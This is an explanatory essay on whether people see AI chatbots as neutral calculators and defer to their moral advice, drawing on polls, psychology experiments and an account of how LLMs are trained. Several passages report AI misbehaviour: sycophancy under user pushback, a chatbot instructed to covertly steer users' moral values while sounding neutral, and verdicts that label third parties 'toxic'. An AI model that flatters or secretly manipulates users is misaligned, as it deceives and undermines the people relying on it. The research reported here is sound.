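# The belief that AI is a neutral calculator, and moral deference to chatbots

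## What it means to call AI a neutral calculator

Many people think of artificial intelligence (AI) as a neutral calculator, a machine that works out its answers impartially, so that they reflect nobody's values. This description fits a spreadsheet well enough, but it became harder to assess once people began asking moral questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each of these runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce likely continuations and is then trained further to answer as its developer wants. Psychologists have begun to measure how far people follow chatbots' moral advice. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should adopt a moral view on another person's word, let alone a machine's.

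Suppose a man has promised to spend Saturday helping his sister move house, and on Thursday a friend offers him a ticket to a cup final. He describes the situation to a chatbot and asks whether it would be wrong to go to the match. The reply calmly sets out a few considerations and concludes that he should keep his promise unless his sister can easily find other help. If a colleague had told him this, he might have wondered whether the colleague disliked football or was fond of his sister, but he may never wonder whether the chatbot's answer is biased.

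Researchers call a case like his an everyday dilemma, meaning a common conflict with low stakes. Some users ask for much more. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some, Claude gave definitive verdicts on third parties, using labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship.

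### Five meanings of "neutral"

If the man called his chatbot neutral, he could mean that it gives the same answer every time, whoever asks the question. He could mean that it has no feelings, so affection and irritation don't affect its answer. He could mean that it has no stake in the decision, since it will not get the ticket if he turns it down. He could also mean that it has no bias towards any political party, ethnic group or side in a family quarrel, or that it has no values and its answer follows from the facts alone.

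All five go together in a pocket calculator, which is probably why people move so easily from one to another. They don't all go together in the tool that *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) describes. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed it with the University of Cambridge to help decide who should get bail. It can make two kinds of error. A "dangerous error" is releasing someone who then violently reoffends, and a "cautious error" is holding someone who would not have reoffended. The designers made dangerous errors count for more, and the resulting model makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones.

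A simplified version shows how the tool depends on a value judgment. Let *p* be the probability that a suspect will violently reoffend, *D* the harm of releasing someone who does, and *C* the harm of holding someone who would not. Releasing the suspect has an expected harm of *pD*, and holding the suspect has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. A tool that minimises expected harm will hold anyone for whom *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). If *D* and *C* are equal, the threshold is one half. If *D* is three times *C*, the threshold falls to one quarter, and the tool will hold a suspect with a 30% risk whom it would otherwise have released. Crime data cannot settle the ratio of *D* to *C*, so somebody has to decide how much harm to a wrongly held suspect matters compared with harm to the victim of an assault.

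A tool of this kind can return the same output for the same input, has no feelings and gains nothing from anyone's detention, but it still has values in its weights. Whether it is also biased depends partly on what one means by fairness. Manley points out that designers can choose among several mathematical definitions, many of which cannot hold at the same time. For example, two groups may have similar overall error rates while one suffers most of the cautious errors. Still, on Manley's reading, the limited research suggests that machine learning is less biased than human decision makers, though far from free of bias.

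A chatbot can easily sound neutral without being neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to keep its tone "respectful, neutral, calm, and concise" while it steered users towards higher or lower moral ratings, and not to reveal the direction.

### From Leibniz to mechanical objectivity

The hope that calculation could settle disputes is much older than computers. In the late seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a symbolic language in which every concept would have its own sign and every valid inference would be a calculation. Two people who disagreed could then say "let us calculate". Leibniz meant this to cover metaphysics and morals as well as geometry. He never produced the language. It would have required agreement on what the signs for "just" or "harm" should stand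 for, and people in a moral dispute would have disagreed about that.

A more modest ideal took hold in science and administration. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison called it mechanical objectivity, and Theodore Porter traced a similar ideal in accounting. The sociologist Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, draws on all three and defines it as the impersonal application of standardised rules, without interpretation or discretion. A photograph of a specimen is objective in this sense, unlike a drawing, because the person drawing chooses what to emphasise. A bureaucracy aims for the same objectivity when it applies one rule to every applicant. Algorithms came to look like they achieved this ideal in large part because machines have no inclinations of their own, while people need self-discipline to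 follow a rule against theirs.

Mechanical objectivity provides consistency, but it does not remove bias or values. Schenk gives the example of an algorithm that predicts reoffending. It can follow its rules perfectly and produce the same output from the same input, yet still discriminate against people of colour or predict badly. Not everyone considers the absence of feeling a virtue, either. A rule that fines a driver who came back three minutes late because she was helping a friend is impartial, but many people would think it stupid. When Schenk asked 793 students in Switzerland about AI as a judge in criminal courts, both mechanical objectivity and the capacity to understand another person's emotions and motives affected their answers.

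### How a chatbot comes to answer a moral question

The bail tool at least applies a fixed formula, whereas an LLM reaches its answers less directly. In the first stage of training, the program receives a passage of text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After an enormous number of rounds, the program can continue a sermon, a court judgment or an advice column, each in its own style. This training also gives it many moral outlooks, in proportions that depend on what people wrote and what the developer included.

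Next, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. As Sharma and colleagues explain, developers commonly train a second program, a preference model, to predict those marks. They then use its scores as a reward, which makes the kind of answers people liked more likely. If the raters prefer replies that take promises seriously, the man with the ticket will hear more about his promise. A known side effect of this method is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because people often rate agreement highly.

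Developers now also use written principles to produce or grade further training examples. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the company wants its model "to have good values". Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one way to use such a document in training. The model writes two responses to an invented relationship problem, and a separate copy grades how well they follow the constitution.

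When the man finally sends his question, the model computes probabilities for the first word of a reply, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a question *q* and a reply made up of the words *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the probability of the whole reply is

P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*wₙ* | *q*, *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁).

Many current models write out their reasoning in the same way before they reply. They do a lot of calculation to work out which words should come next, given the texts, the ratings and the principles. Chatbots usually pick words with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies.

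A user's reaction can also change the answer. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they did not. A model classified the conversations and may have misjudged some, but a gap that large counts against the view that a chatbot applies a fixed rule, as a calculator does, regardless of whether the user likes the result.

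So the man's chatbot isn't neutral in at least two of the five senses, because its answers can vary and its developer deliberately gave it values. It has nothing to gain from what he does on Saturday, although the company behind it has a commercial interest in his coming back.

### Trolley cases and two kinds of moral judgment

Even if a chatbot worked out moral answers by strict calculation, it would still need something to count or some rule to apply, and moral philosophers disagree about what that should be. Their standard illustration is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed.

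In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the bystander is on a footbridge next to a large stranger and can save the five only by pushing the stranger onto the track, where the stranger's body will stop the trolley but the stranger will die. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which someone can kill or harm one person to save several.

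In utilitarian judgment, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. Both versions weigh five deaths against one, so the bystander should pull the switch and should also push. (In real life a utilitarian might have doubts about pushing because the plan could fail, but here it is stipulated to work.) In rule-based judgment, which philosophers call deontological, some duties and prohibitions bind people even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. Many deontologists accept the switch and reject the push, because on the bridge the bystander uses the stranger's body as the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a foreseen side effect of saving the five. Most participants in studies of the two cases also accept the switch and reject the push.

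The picture of AI as a calculator best fits utilitarian judgment, because utilitarianism requires adding things up. But an unfeeling and perfectly consistent machine need not favour the push. If its single rule were "never kill an innocent person", it would leave both the switch and the stranger alone. Whoever chooses between that program and a utilitarian one has taken a side in a moral dispute before either machine runs. The same is true of the Saturday promise. A utilitarian compares the sister's trouble with the pleasure of the match, while a deontologist starts from the promise.

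### How many people ask chatbots for advice

Asking chatbots for advice is now common, particularly among the young. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice of some kind and 82% had used it to look up information (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only one in ten of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed used them for emotional support.

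Counting conversations gives lower figures than counting people, because someone who asked about a quarrel once may have asked about spreadsheets a hundred times. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), classed about 29% of messages as practical guidance, but that category includes tutoring and how-to questions. Relationships and personal reflection made up about 2%. Anthropic defined guidance more narrowly, as conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do, and these made up roughly 6% of its sample.

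One small sample suggests that some people often ask chatbots about personal decisions, which are closer to moral questions than advice in general is. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The participants had signed up for a study of AI advice, and 43% used chatbots several times a day, so these figures are weak evidence about the general public.

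Good estimates of how often people ask chatbots for moral advice are hard to find. Anthropic sorted its guidance conversations into nine domains, one of which was ethics. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance accounted for 76% of them. Ethics and several other domains made up the remaining 24%, so ethics accounted for less than about 1.5% of all conversations. That ceiling applies only to conversations in which ethics was the most prominent topic, and the conversation of the man with the ticket might well have been classified under relationships.

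In 2025, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans specifically how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*). People who were more religious did so more often, mainly because they seek moral advice more often from all sorts of sources, and to a lesser extent because they see chatbots as having more moral authority. The surveys were taken at a single time, so these correlations cannot show that the sense of authority came first.

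Heavy reliance looks rare by comparison. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which a user systematically hands moral judgment to the model, for instance by saying they trust only its ethical guidance, and found between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative assumption, that would mean at least 10,000 such conversations daily.

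### The argument from neutrality to deference

Zheng and colleagues are careful not to claim that people who seek a chatbot's moral advice go on to follow it. That caution is sensible, because a good deal has to be true before the belief in a neutral calculator becomes a reason to change how chatbots talk about right and wrong. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Many people think AI is neutral, in at least one of the five senses.
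2. They extend this belief to moral questions. Someone could trust a chatbot to be impartial about tax law and still not think it fit to judge a broken promise.
3. The belief makes them follow a chatbot's moral advice. This is a causal claim. If people follow the advice for some other reason, telling them that AI has values will change little.
4. They follow it by deferring, which means that they adopt the judgment because the chatbot gave it. The alternative is persuasion by reasons, in which they weigh the reasons in the reply and find them good.
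5. Deferring to a chatbot on a moral question is a mistake, either because the advice is unreliable or because people ought to reach moral judgments through their own understanding.
6. So developers should change how their models present moral guidance, in ways that make users less likely to take a verdict on trust.

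## How many people believe AI is neutral

The argument begins with the claim that many people think AI is neutral. This is hard to check because pollsters often ask whether people trust AI instead, and the few who ask about neutrality don't all mean the same thing by it. Psychologists have studied the belief as part of a wider stereotype about machines.

### The machine heuristic

In 2019, the communication researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people book a flight through an online agent, which was either a machine or a human. People gave their credit card details more readily to the machine, especially if they already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Sundar and Kim called this belief the machine heuristic. It is a mental shortcut that lets people assume a machine will do a job better than a person would, without finding out how that particular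 machine works.

Other researchers have since applied the heuristic to bias, which is closer to neutrality than credit card security is. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues describe it as a tendency to see AI systems as following fixed rules, without emotions or personal interests, and so as less biased than a human in the same role. Those first three traits are close to three of the things the man with the football ticket could have meant by "neutral". People go on to conclude that the system is unbiased, but that doesn't follow, because an algorithm can apply its rules perfectly and still discriminate, as in Schenk's example.

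In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a scale for how strongly a person holds the stereotype, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions, then wrote questionnaire items based on the answers and their own definition of the concept. Another 448 people filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers looked for groups of items that people tended to answer alike. They then surveyed 411 more people to check that the same groups appeared. This left seven items that measure how strongly someone holds the stereotype, plus six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

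The seven items reflect the heuristic, so someone who holds it strongly should score high on all of them. The six groups of labels are "formative", meaning that they make up the heuristic, as income and education might make up social status. These components need not go together, just as a poor person can be well educated. Someone can therefore have a strong machine heuristic because he considers machines expert and efficient, without considering them particularly fair.

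People who see a machine as "rigid" may trust or distrust it for that reason. An official who cannot bend the rules cannot favor a friend, but also cannot make allowances for a good excuse. Greussing and colleagues mention a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack the flexibility of human judgment.

The "expert" part of the stereotype seems fairly popular. In a YouGov poll summarised in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026), 44% of Americans said that AI is better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge, and 18% said it is worse. They were more divided on complex reasoning, where 33% said AI is better and 28% said it is worse. Respondents are less favourable towards AI in polls that mention bias.

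### What pollsters have asked

*Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports the most direct poll on this question. In June 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, as a "neutral" tool. About 35% chose "Yes, it is a neutral tool. It all depends on how it is used." About 39% chose the answer that AI comes with "a set of assumptions" that stop it being neutral however people use it, and 26% were unsure. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so the two groups were about the same size.

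The "yes" answer combines the belief that AI is neutral with the belief that "it all depends on how it is used." The second is an old view about tools in general, which gives any credit or blame to the person using them. Someone could hold this view of chatbots and still think that their answers usually have a political slant, since a careful user can allow for the slant and a propagandist can exploit it. Other people could reject the "neutral tool" answer because developers build assumptions into their products, yet still expect a chatbot to judge a quarrel more impartially than a colleague would. The share of Americans who think that a chatbot's answers have no slant could therefore be higher or lower than 35%.

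YouGov (2026) asked something closer to this in a survey of 1,099 American adult citizens, conducted from 31 March to 2 April. The question was how much they trusted AI to do each of four things:

| Trust AI to… | A great deal or a fair amount | Not much or not at all | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate information | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Create original ideas | 38% | 52% | 11% |
| Make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% | 12% |
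| Make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% | 13% |

More people trusted AI to be accurate than to be unbiased. If neutrality were its main attraction, one would expect the reverse. Even fewer trusted it with ethical decisions. At most 23% trusted it to be both unbiased and ethical, and the true figure is probably lower because the two groups are unlikely to overlap completely.

In the same survey, people compared AI with professionals at various jobs. Only 10% thought AI was better than people at judging court cases, and 57% thought it was worse. Impartiality is perhaps more central to judging than to any other job, so a strong and common belief in neutral machines should have shown up in these answers. Respondents may have thought an AI judge would be impartial but incompetent in other ways, in which case they gave impartiality little weight.

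The Center Square's *Poll* found a similar amount of distrust in June 2026, when 57% of 2,585 voters said that they trusted AI "not very much" or "not at all" to provide accurate and unbiased information. This question also combines accuracy with bias, so a voter who had seen a chatbot invent a court case might answer "not at all" without suspecting it of bias.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. The survey had no question on neutrality itself, but 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. That statement fits the view of AI as a calculator. However, a machine that only follows instructions will also follow biased ones, so some of the 42% may think that a chatbot gives the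 views of the company that made it. Only 29% agreed that developers design these systems to operate in the public's best interest, and even fewer thought that the systems can distinguish true from false (26%) or right from wrong (20%).

### Why some users find chatbots unbiased

Polls rarely show what people mean when they call AI unbiased, so interviews are more useful for that. In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation, interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India, all of whom used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots and others considered chatbots less biased than other sources, but neither group knew much about how chatbots work.

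Interviewees who trusted chatbots on this point gave at least two reasons. One American expressed the neutral calculator belief in nearly pure form, saying that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information. Others thought that chatbots are balanced because they draw on many sources. An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library", and another used the chatbot Perplexity to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. Many of the Indian interviewees wanted to use chatbots to escape mainstream media bias, although chatbots learn largely from text that includes those same media.

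The two reasons are open to different objections. Someone who thinks that a chatbot has no opinions would have to change his mind if he learned that developers train it to have values. Someone who thinks of it as a library could accept this and still ask, as one American did, how much weight the chatbot gives to each source. He wondered whether an answer might draw 70% on Fox News and only 30% on CNN, and wanted the split closer to even. No other interviewee raised this concern, though it seems to me the obvious one when a chatbot summarizes its sources instead of showing them.

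Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that their interviews cannot show how common these views are. They also recruited only regular users, who have presumably found chatbots useful. The same is true of a smaller Northwestern University study described in the Columbia Journalism Review. In that study, 20 people preferred asking AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI platforms as less biased.

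### Less biased than whom?

In both sets of interviews, people were comparing chatbots with the news media, which many of them distrusted. Answers depend heavily on what chatbots are compared with. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a survey in which chatbots did better than politicians. The survey was part of Global Dialogues, a series covering about 70 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

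The underlying questions were less direct. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the researchers asked people how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and also asked about other people and institutions. *Who do you trust more*, a Project Liberty newsletter from September 2025, reports separately that 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials. So at least 30% (58 minus 28) trusted a chatbot without trusting officials. The share who trusted chatbots *more* could be larger, since people can trust both to different degrees, but these figures don't show that it was 58%.

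Trusting someone to act in your best interests is also different from thinking they are neutral. A good defence lawyer acts in her client's interests, and nobody expects her to be impartial. If the man with the ticket trusts his chatbot in this way, he may expect it to take his side against his sister.

The project also asked whether an AI system or a person would weigh the respondent's interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, a question closer to neutrality. Almost 40% chose the AI and about 31% the person, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*, which draws on Bloomberg's story. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% thought an AI should overrule the authorities or set existing rules aside when its calculations point to a better result. But only 3.7% were willing to let AI make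 decisions on their own behalf.

The Global Dialogues participants were probably keener on AI than most people. About 67% of them used it for emotional support at least once a month, whereas Pew found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for that purpose at all. The surveys covered different populations, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to treat the Global Dialogues figures as typical of adults worldwide.

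Still, one of the project's results may indicate how people think of chatbots. About 55% trusted them, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. Someone who thought a chatbot's answers expressed its developer's values would have reason to trust the two about equally. Many people apparently don't make this connection, or they have found the product useful and judge it on that basis.

Family doctors and public research institutions were the only sources that ranked above chatbots. This fits the result of an experiment in Germany in which Greussing and colleagues compared a chatbot with a scientist. They expected people to rate the chatbot higher, reasoning that people suspect scientists of having personal opinions and interests. In February 2024, they asked 1,059 people to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read equivalent information,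 but some thought it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others thought it came from a human scientist. The text appeared gradually, as in a live chat, for half of each group and all at once for the other half.

Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, and more objective. The gap in objectivity was modest, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary around the average), but it went against the researchers' prediction. The chatbot still scored well above the midpoint for trustworthiness. It seems that people can regard a chatbot as fairly objective without thinking it more objective than a scientist.

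The live-chat format made both sources seem more objective. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because the format feels more human. This is weak evidence against the idea that people will stop seeing AI as an impartial machine once it talks to them like a person, although participants only watched a conversation rather than taking part in one.

### When an algorithm discriminates

Sunscreen advice gives people little reason to think about bias. Psychologists have run a more direct test by describing a biased outcome and varying only who caused it. For example, some people might read that a manager turned down far more women than men for a job, while others read that an algorithm did. People who judged only the result would see the same amount of bias in both cases.

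*Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (Bonezzi and Ostinelli, 2021) found that people were less likely to see decisions that led to gender or racial disparities as biased when an algorithm, rather than a person, made them. The paper's explanation is that people think an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies its rules blindly to everyone, which looks like equal treatment. Members of the stigmatised groups had the same perception, and it made people less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory result.

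In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with participants who included technology workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. This was mainly because they did not think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

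I think people who believe AI is neutral are partly right. A hiring algorithm doesn't dislike women, and it is reasonable to be angrier with a manager who does. But the algorithm can still be biased, and its lack of a motive doesn't excuse the company using it. If a woman loses a job because the algorithm learned from decades of hiring men, she is no better off than if a manager had rejected her out of dislike.

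These experiments are the best evidence that something like the neutral calculator belief affects people's judgments, because they did not ask participants to describe their own beliefs about AI. A person who would tell a pollster that AI is biased might still react more mildly to an algorithm's discrimination than to a human's. But the experiments show only that people see less bias in an algorithm than in a human who does the same thing, not that they see none. The experiments also involved algorithms that sorted job applicants, rather than ones that gave advice.

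### What people see in political answers

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells chatbot users when an answer is slanted, so they have to notice it themselves. Andrew Hall of Stanford University and two colleagues tested whether people do. They asked 24 LLMs from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

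On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Because Democrats largely agreed with them, the Republicans' ratings are harder to dismiss as partisan suspicion. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated on average as close to neutral, so they were not simply applying one opinion of AI to every answer.

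This is hard to reconcile with a firm, general belief that AI has no bias. However, the researchers asked people to rate political slant, and people are more likely to find a slant when asked to look for one. Nobody asked the man with the ticket to look for one, and his question wasn't about party politics, where Americans have had a lot of practice in spotting which side a speaker is on. An answer that favours keeping promises over seizing opportunities is also slanted, but that kind of slant has no familiar label.

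In the same study, when the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, people rated the answers as less biased and higher in quality, and were more willing to trust them. These answers tended to include words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". One of Google's models, for example, set out strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty debate and noted the lack of consensus. Hall points out that people may perceive a false answer as neutral and a true one as slanted.

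### How firmly people hold the belief

Many people haven't settled on a view. A quarter of Verasight's respondents were unsure whether AI is a neutral tool, and several interviewees ran out of things to say when they tried to explain their opinions about bias. One wondered where the chatbot got its information, then said they didn't know.

Opinions can also change quickly, and politics seems to play a part. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, while overall confidence had barely changed at 46%. Being confident that AI will serve the public is different from believing it is neutral. But if such attitudes depended mainly on people's views of what machines are like, the two parties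 would probably have moved in the same direction.

A short warning, however, does very little. In an earlier German experiment with 508 participants, Greussing and colleagues told half of them that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor in quality. The warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity only slightly, by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in the information, but excluding them made no real difference. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots mattered far more, and those who liked chatbots rated this one as more objective. Ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness rose together so closely that they may partly reflect a single overall impression. Only experiments that change perceived bias directly can separate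 perceived objectivity from trust.

I'd guess that roughly a third of American adults, or more than 80 million people, believe that AI is neutral or unbiased in some sense. That isn't the standard view, since a majority tell pollsters they don't trust AI to be unbiased. The belief is probably more common among regular users, and there are few good figures for most other countries. It is strongest when people compare AI with a politician, a news channel or a prejudiced manager, and weaker when they compare a chatbot with a scientist or read its answers on party politics. Most people do not hold it firmly enough to want an AI judge, and fewer trust AI to make ethical decisions than to make unbiased ones.

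## Preference for algorithms and distrust of them on moral questions

Polls of people's general opinions of AI may not reliably predict what they do with a particular piece of advice. Psychologists have therefore given people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. People tend to favour the algorithm when estimating a stranger's weight, but they trust a human advisor more on whether to kill one person to save several.

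### Measuring how far advice moves people

The usual measure for numerical questions is weight on advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 183 pounds. She reads advice that puts his weight at 163 pounds, and lowers her guess to 177. Her weight on advice is (177 − 183) / (163 − 183), or 0.3, because she moved 6 pounds out of a possible 20. If she had ignored the advice it would be 0, and if she had adopted it completely it would be 1. (If her first guess had been 163, the formula would require dividing by zero, so it can't measure people who already agree with the advice.)

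Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally average that person's guess with her own, giving each a weight of 0.5. Most people move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), partly because they are too confident in their own judgment. A low weight on an algorithm's advice therefore shows distrust of algorithms only if it is lower than the weight the person would put on the same advice from a human.

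### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore made that comparison with the photograph task. All 202 participants received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and a pound below the true weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from past participants. (Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.) On average, the first group moved 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice, and the second group moved 30%. Someone who started at 183 pounds would therefore end at 174 if told the advice came from an algorithm and 177 if told it came from people.

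Logg and colleagues then tried questions that seem less suited to a machine. People who forecast the chart positions of pop songs gave a weight of 0.37 to advice from an algorithm and 0.21 to advice from other people. Others predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a potential date, and how much the stranger would enjoy dinner with that person. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.38 and human advice 0.26. The team also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment, to predict the dating result, and these researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

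The human advice in these experiments came from ordinary participants, so the results don't show that people would choose an algorithm over a doctor or a priest. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment. In a task about airline traffic, 88% of participants chose to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople who had received the algorithm's advice.

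Many participants seem to have had something like a calculator in mind. When 226 people defined "algorithm", 42% described mathematics, equations or calculation. One person, whose definition fell into a smaller category, wrote that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input every time.

### Aversion after seeing mistakes

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used information such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model used the same information to make its own forecasts. Before the forecasts that counted, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third did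 both. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was a mistake, since the model's forecasts were more accurate in all five studies. Across the studies, 83% of people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet even they chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

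The two papers are compatible because they measured different things. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how accurate the algorithm had been. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had not seen the model's accuracy either, and they either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. So people are often willing to start with an algorithm but abandon it too quickly when it makes a mistake.

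It isn't clear how this applies to moral advice, because nobody gets the equivalent of the student's actual result. If the man with the football ticket keeps his promise to his sister, he won't later get a result that shows whether he was right. A chatbot could therefore give bad moral advice for years without its users getting the kind of feedback that made people give up on the statistical model. But the man may count any answer he strongly disagrees with as a mistake.

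Later reviews haven't found a single attitude to algorithms either. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, cite systematic reviews from 2020 and 2022 that link aversion to the performance gap between algorithm and human and to the decision-maker's characteristics. They add that attitudes depend heavily on context. People generally trust algorithms with decisions that seem objective but hesitate to trust them with subjective ones, especially when morality is involved.

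### Tasks that seem objective

The research on objective and subjective tasks comes largely from Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who ran six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. Their 2019 paper *Let the Machine Decide* describes an experiment with online ads. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on an ad for a human advisor and 1.6% on one for an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the ad for a human and only 0.5% on the one for an algorithm.

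How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a test of two Facebook ads for the same algorithmic dating advice. People were more likely to click on the ad that presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner. Castelo and colleagues also raised trust by making algorithms seem less like calculators. When people read that algorithms can create music and understand emotions, they became as willing to rely on an algorithm for a task framed as intuitive as for one framed as numerical.

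The dating ad results are hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment in which people preferred an algorithm's advice about a stranger's love life. Those people may have preferred it because they were judging for somebody else, an explanation that Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* attributes to Castelo's team. People may be happy to let a formula match two strangers but not want one to choose their own partner. If so, the man with the ticket should be more reluctant to take a chatbot's advice about his own promise than about a colleague's.

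### If people disagree about whether morality has correct answers

Some people think that moral questions have correct answers, as arithmetic questions do, while others think that the answers depend on a person's culture or feelings. One might expect the first group to trust a chatbot more on moral questions, because they think there is a correct answer for it to find.

However, the objective tasks in Castelo's research involved measurable facts, and someone can believe in moral truth without thinking it measurable. A devout woman might be certain that breaking a promise is wrong and that no amount of data bears on the matter. Her neighbour might regard morality as convention and ask a chatbot what most people in the area would think of him if he broke a promise. That is an empirical question, and a program trained on a vast amount of text might answer it well. So he could have more use for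 the chatbot than she does, even though she is the one who believes moral questions have correct answers.

Whether people think a machine can work out the answer should matter more. A utilitarian may see the question of which of two charities prevents more deaths as mostly arithmetic, but see much less for a machine to calculate in whether to forgive his father. If people trust machines more on questions they see as objective, even one person's trust should vary from question to question, and a poll about "ethical decisions" in general will miss this.

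The results on framing also suggest that the man might trust a chatbot's verdict more if it gave his options scores of 7.4 and 5.9, because the scores would make his dilemma look like a calculation. That is a risk, since the scores would add nothing to the advice. This prediction extrapolates from results on dating and stock prices, so it would need its own test.

### Why people distrust machines on moral matters

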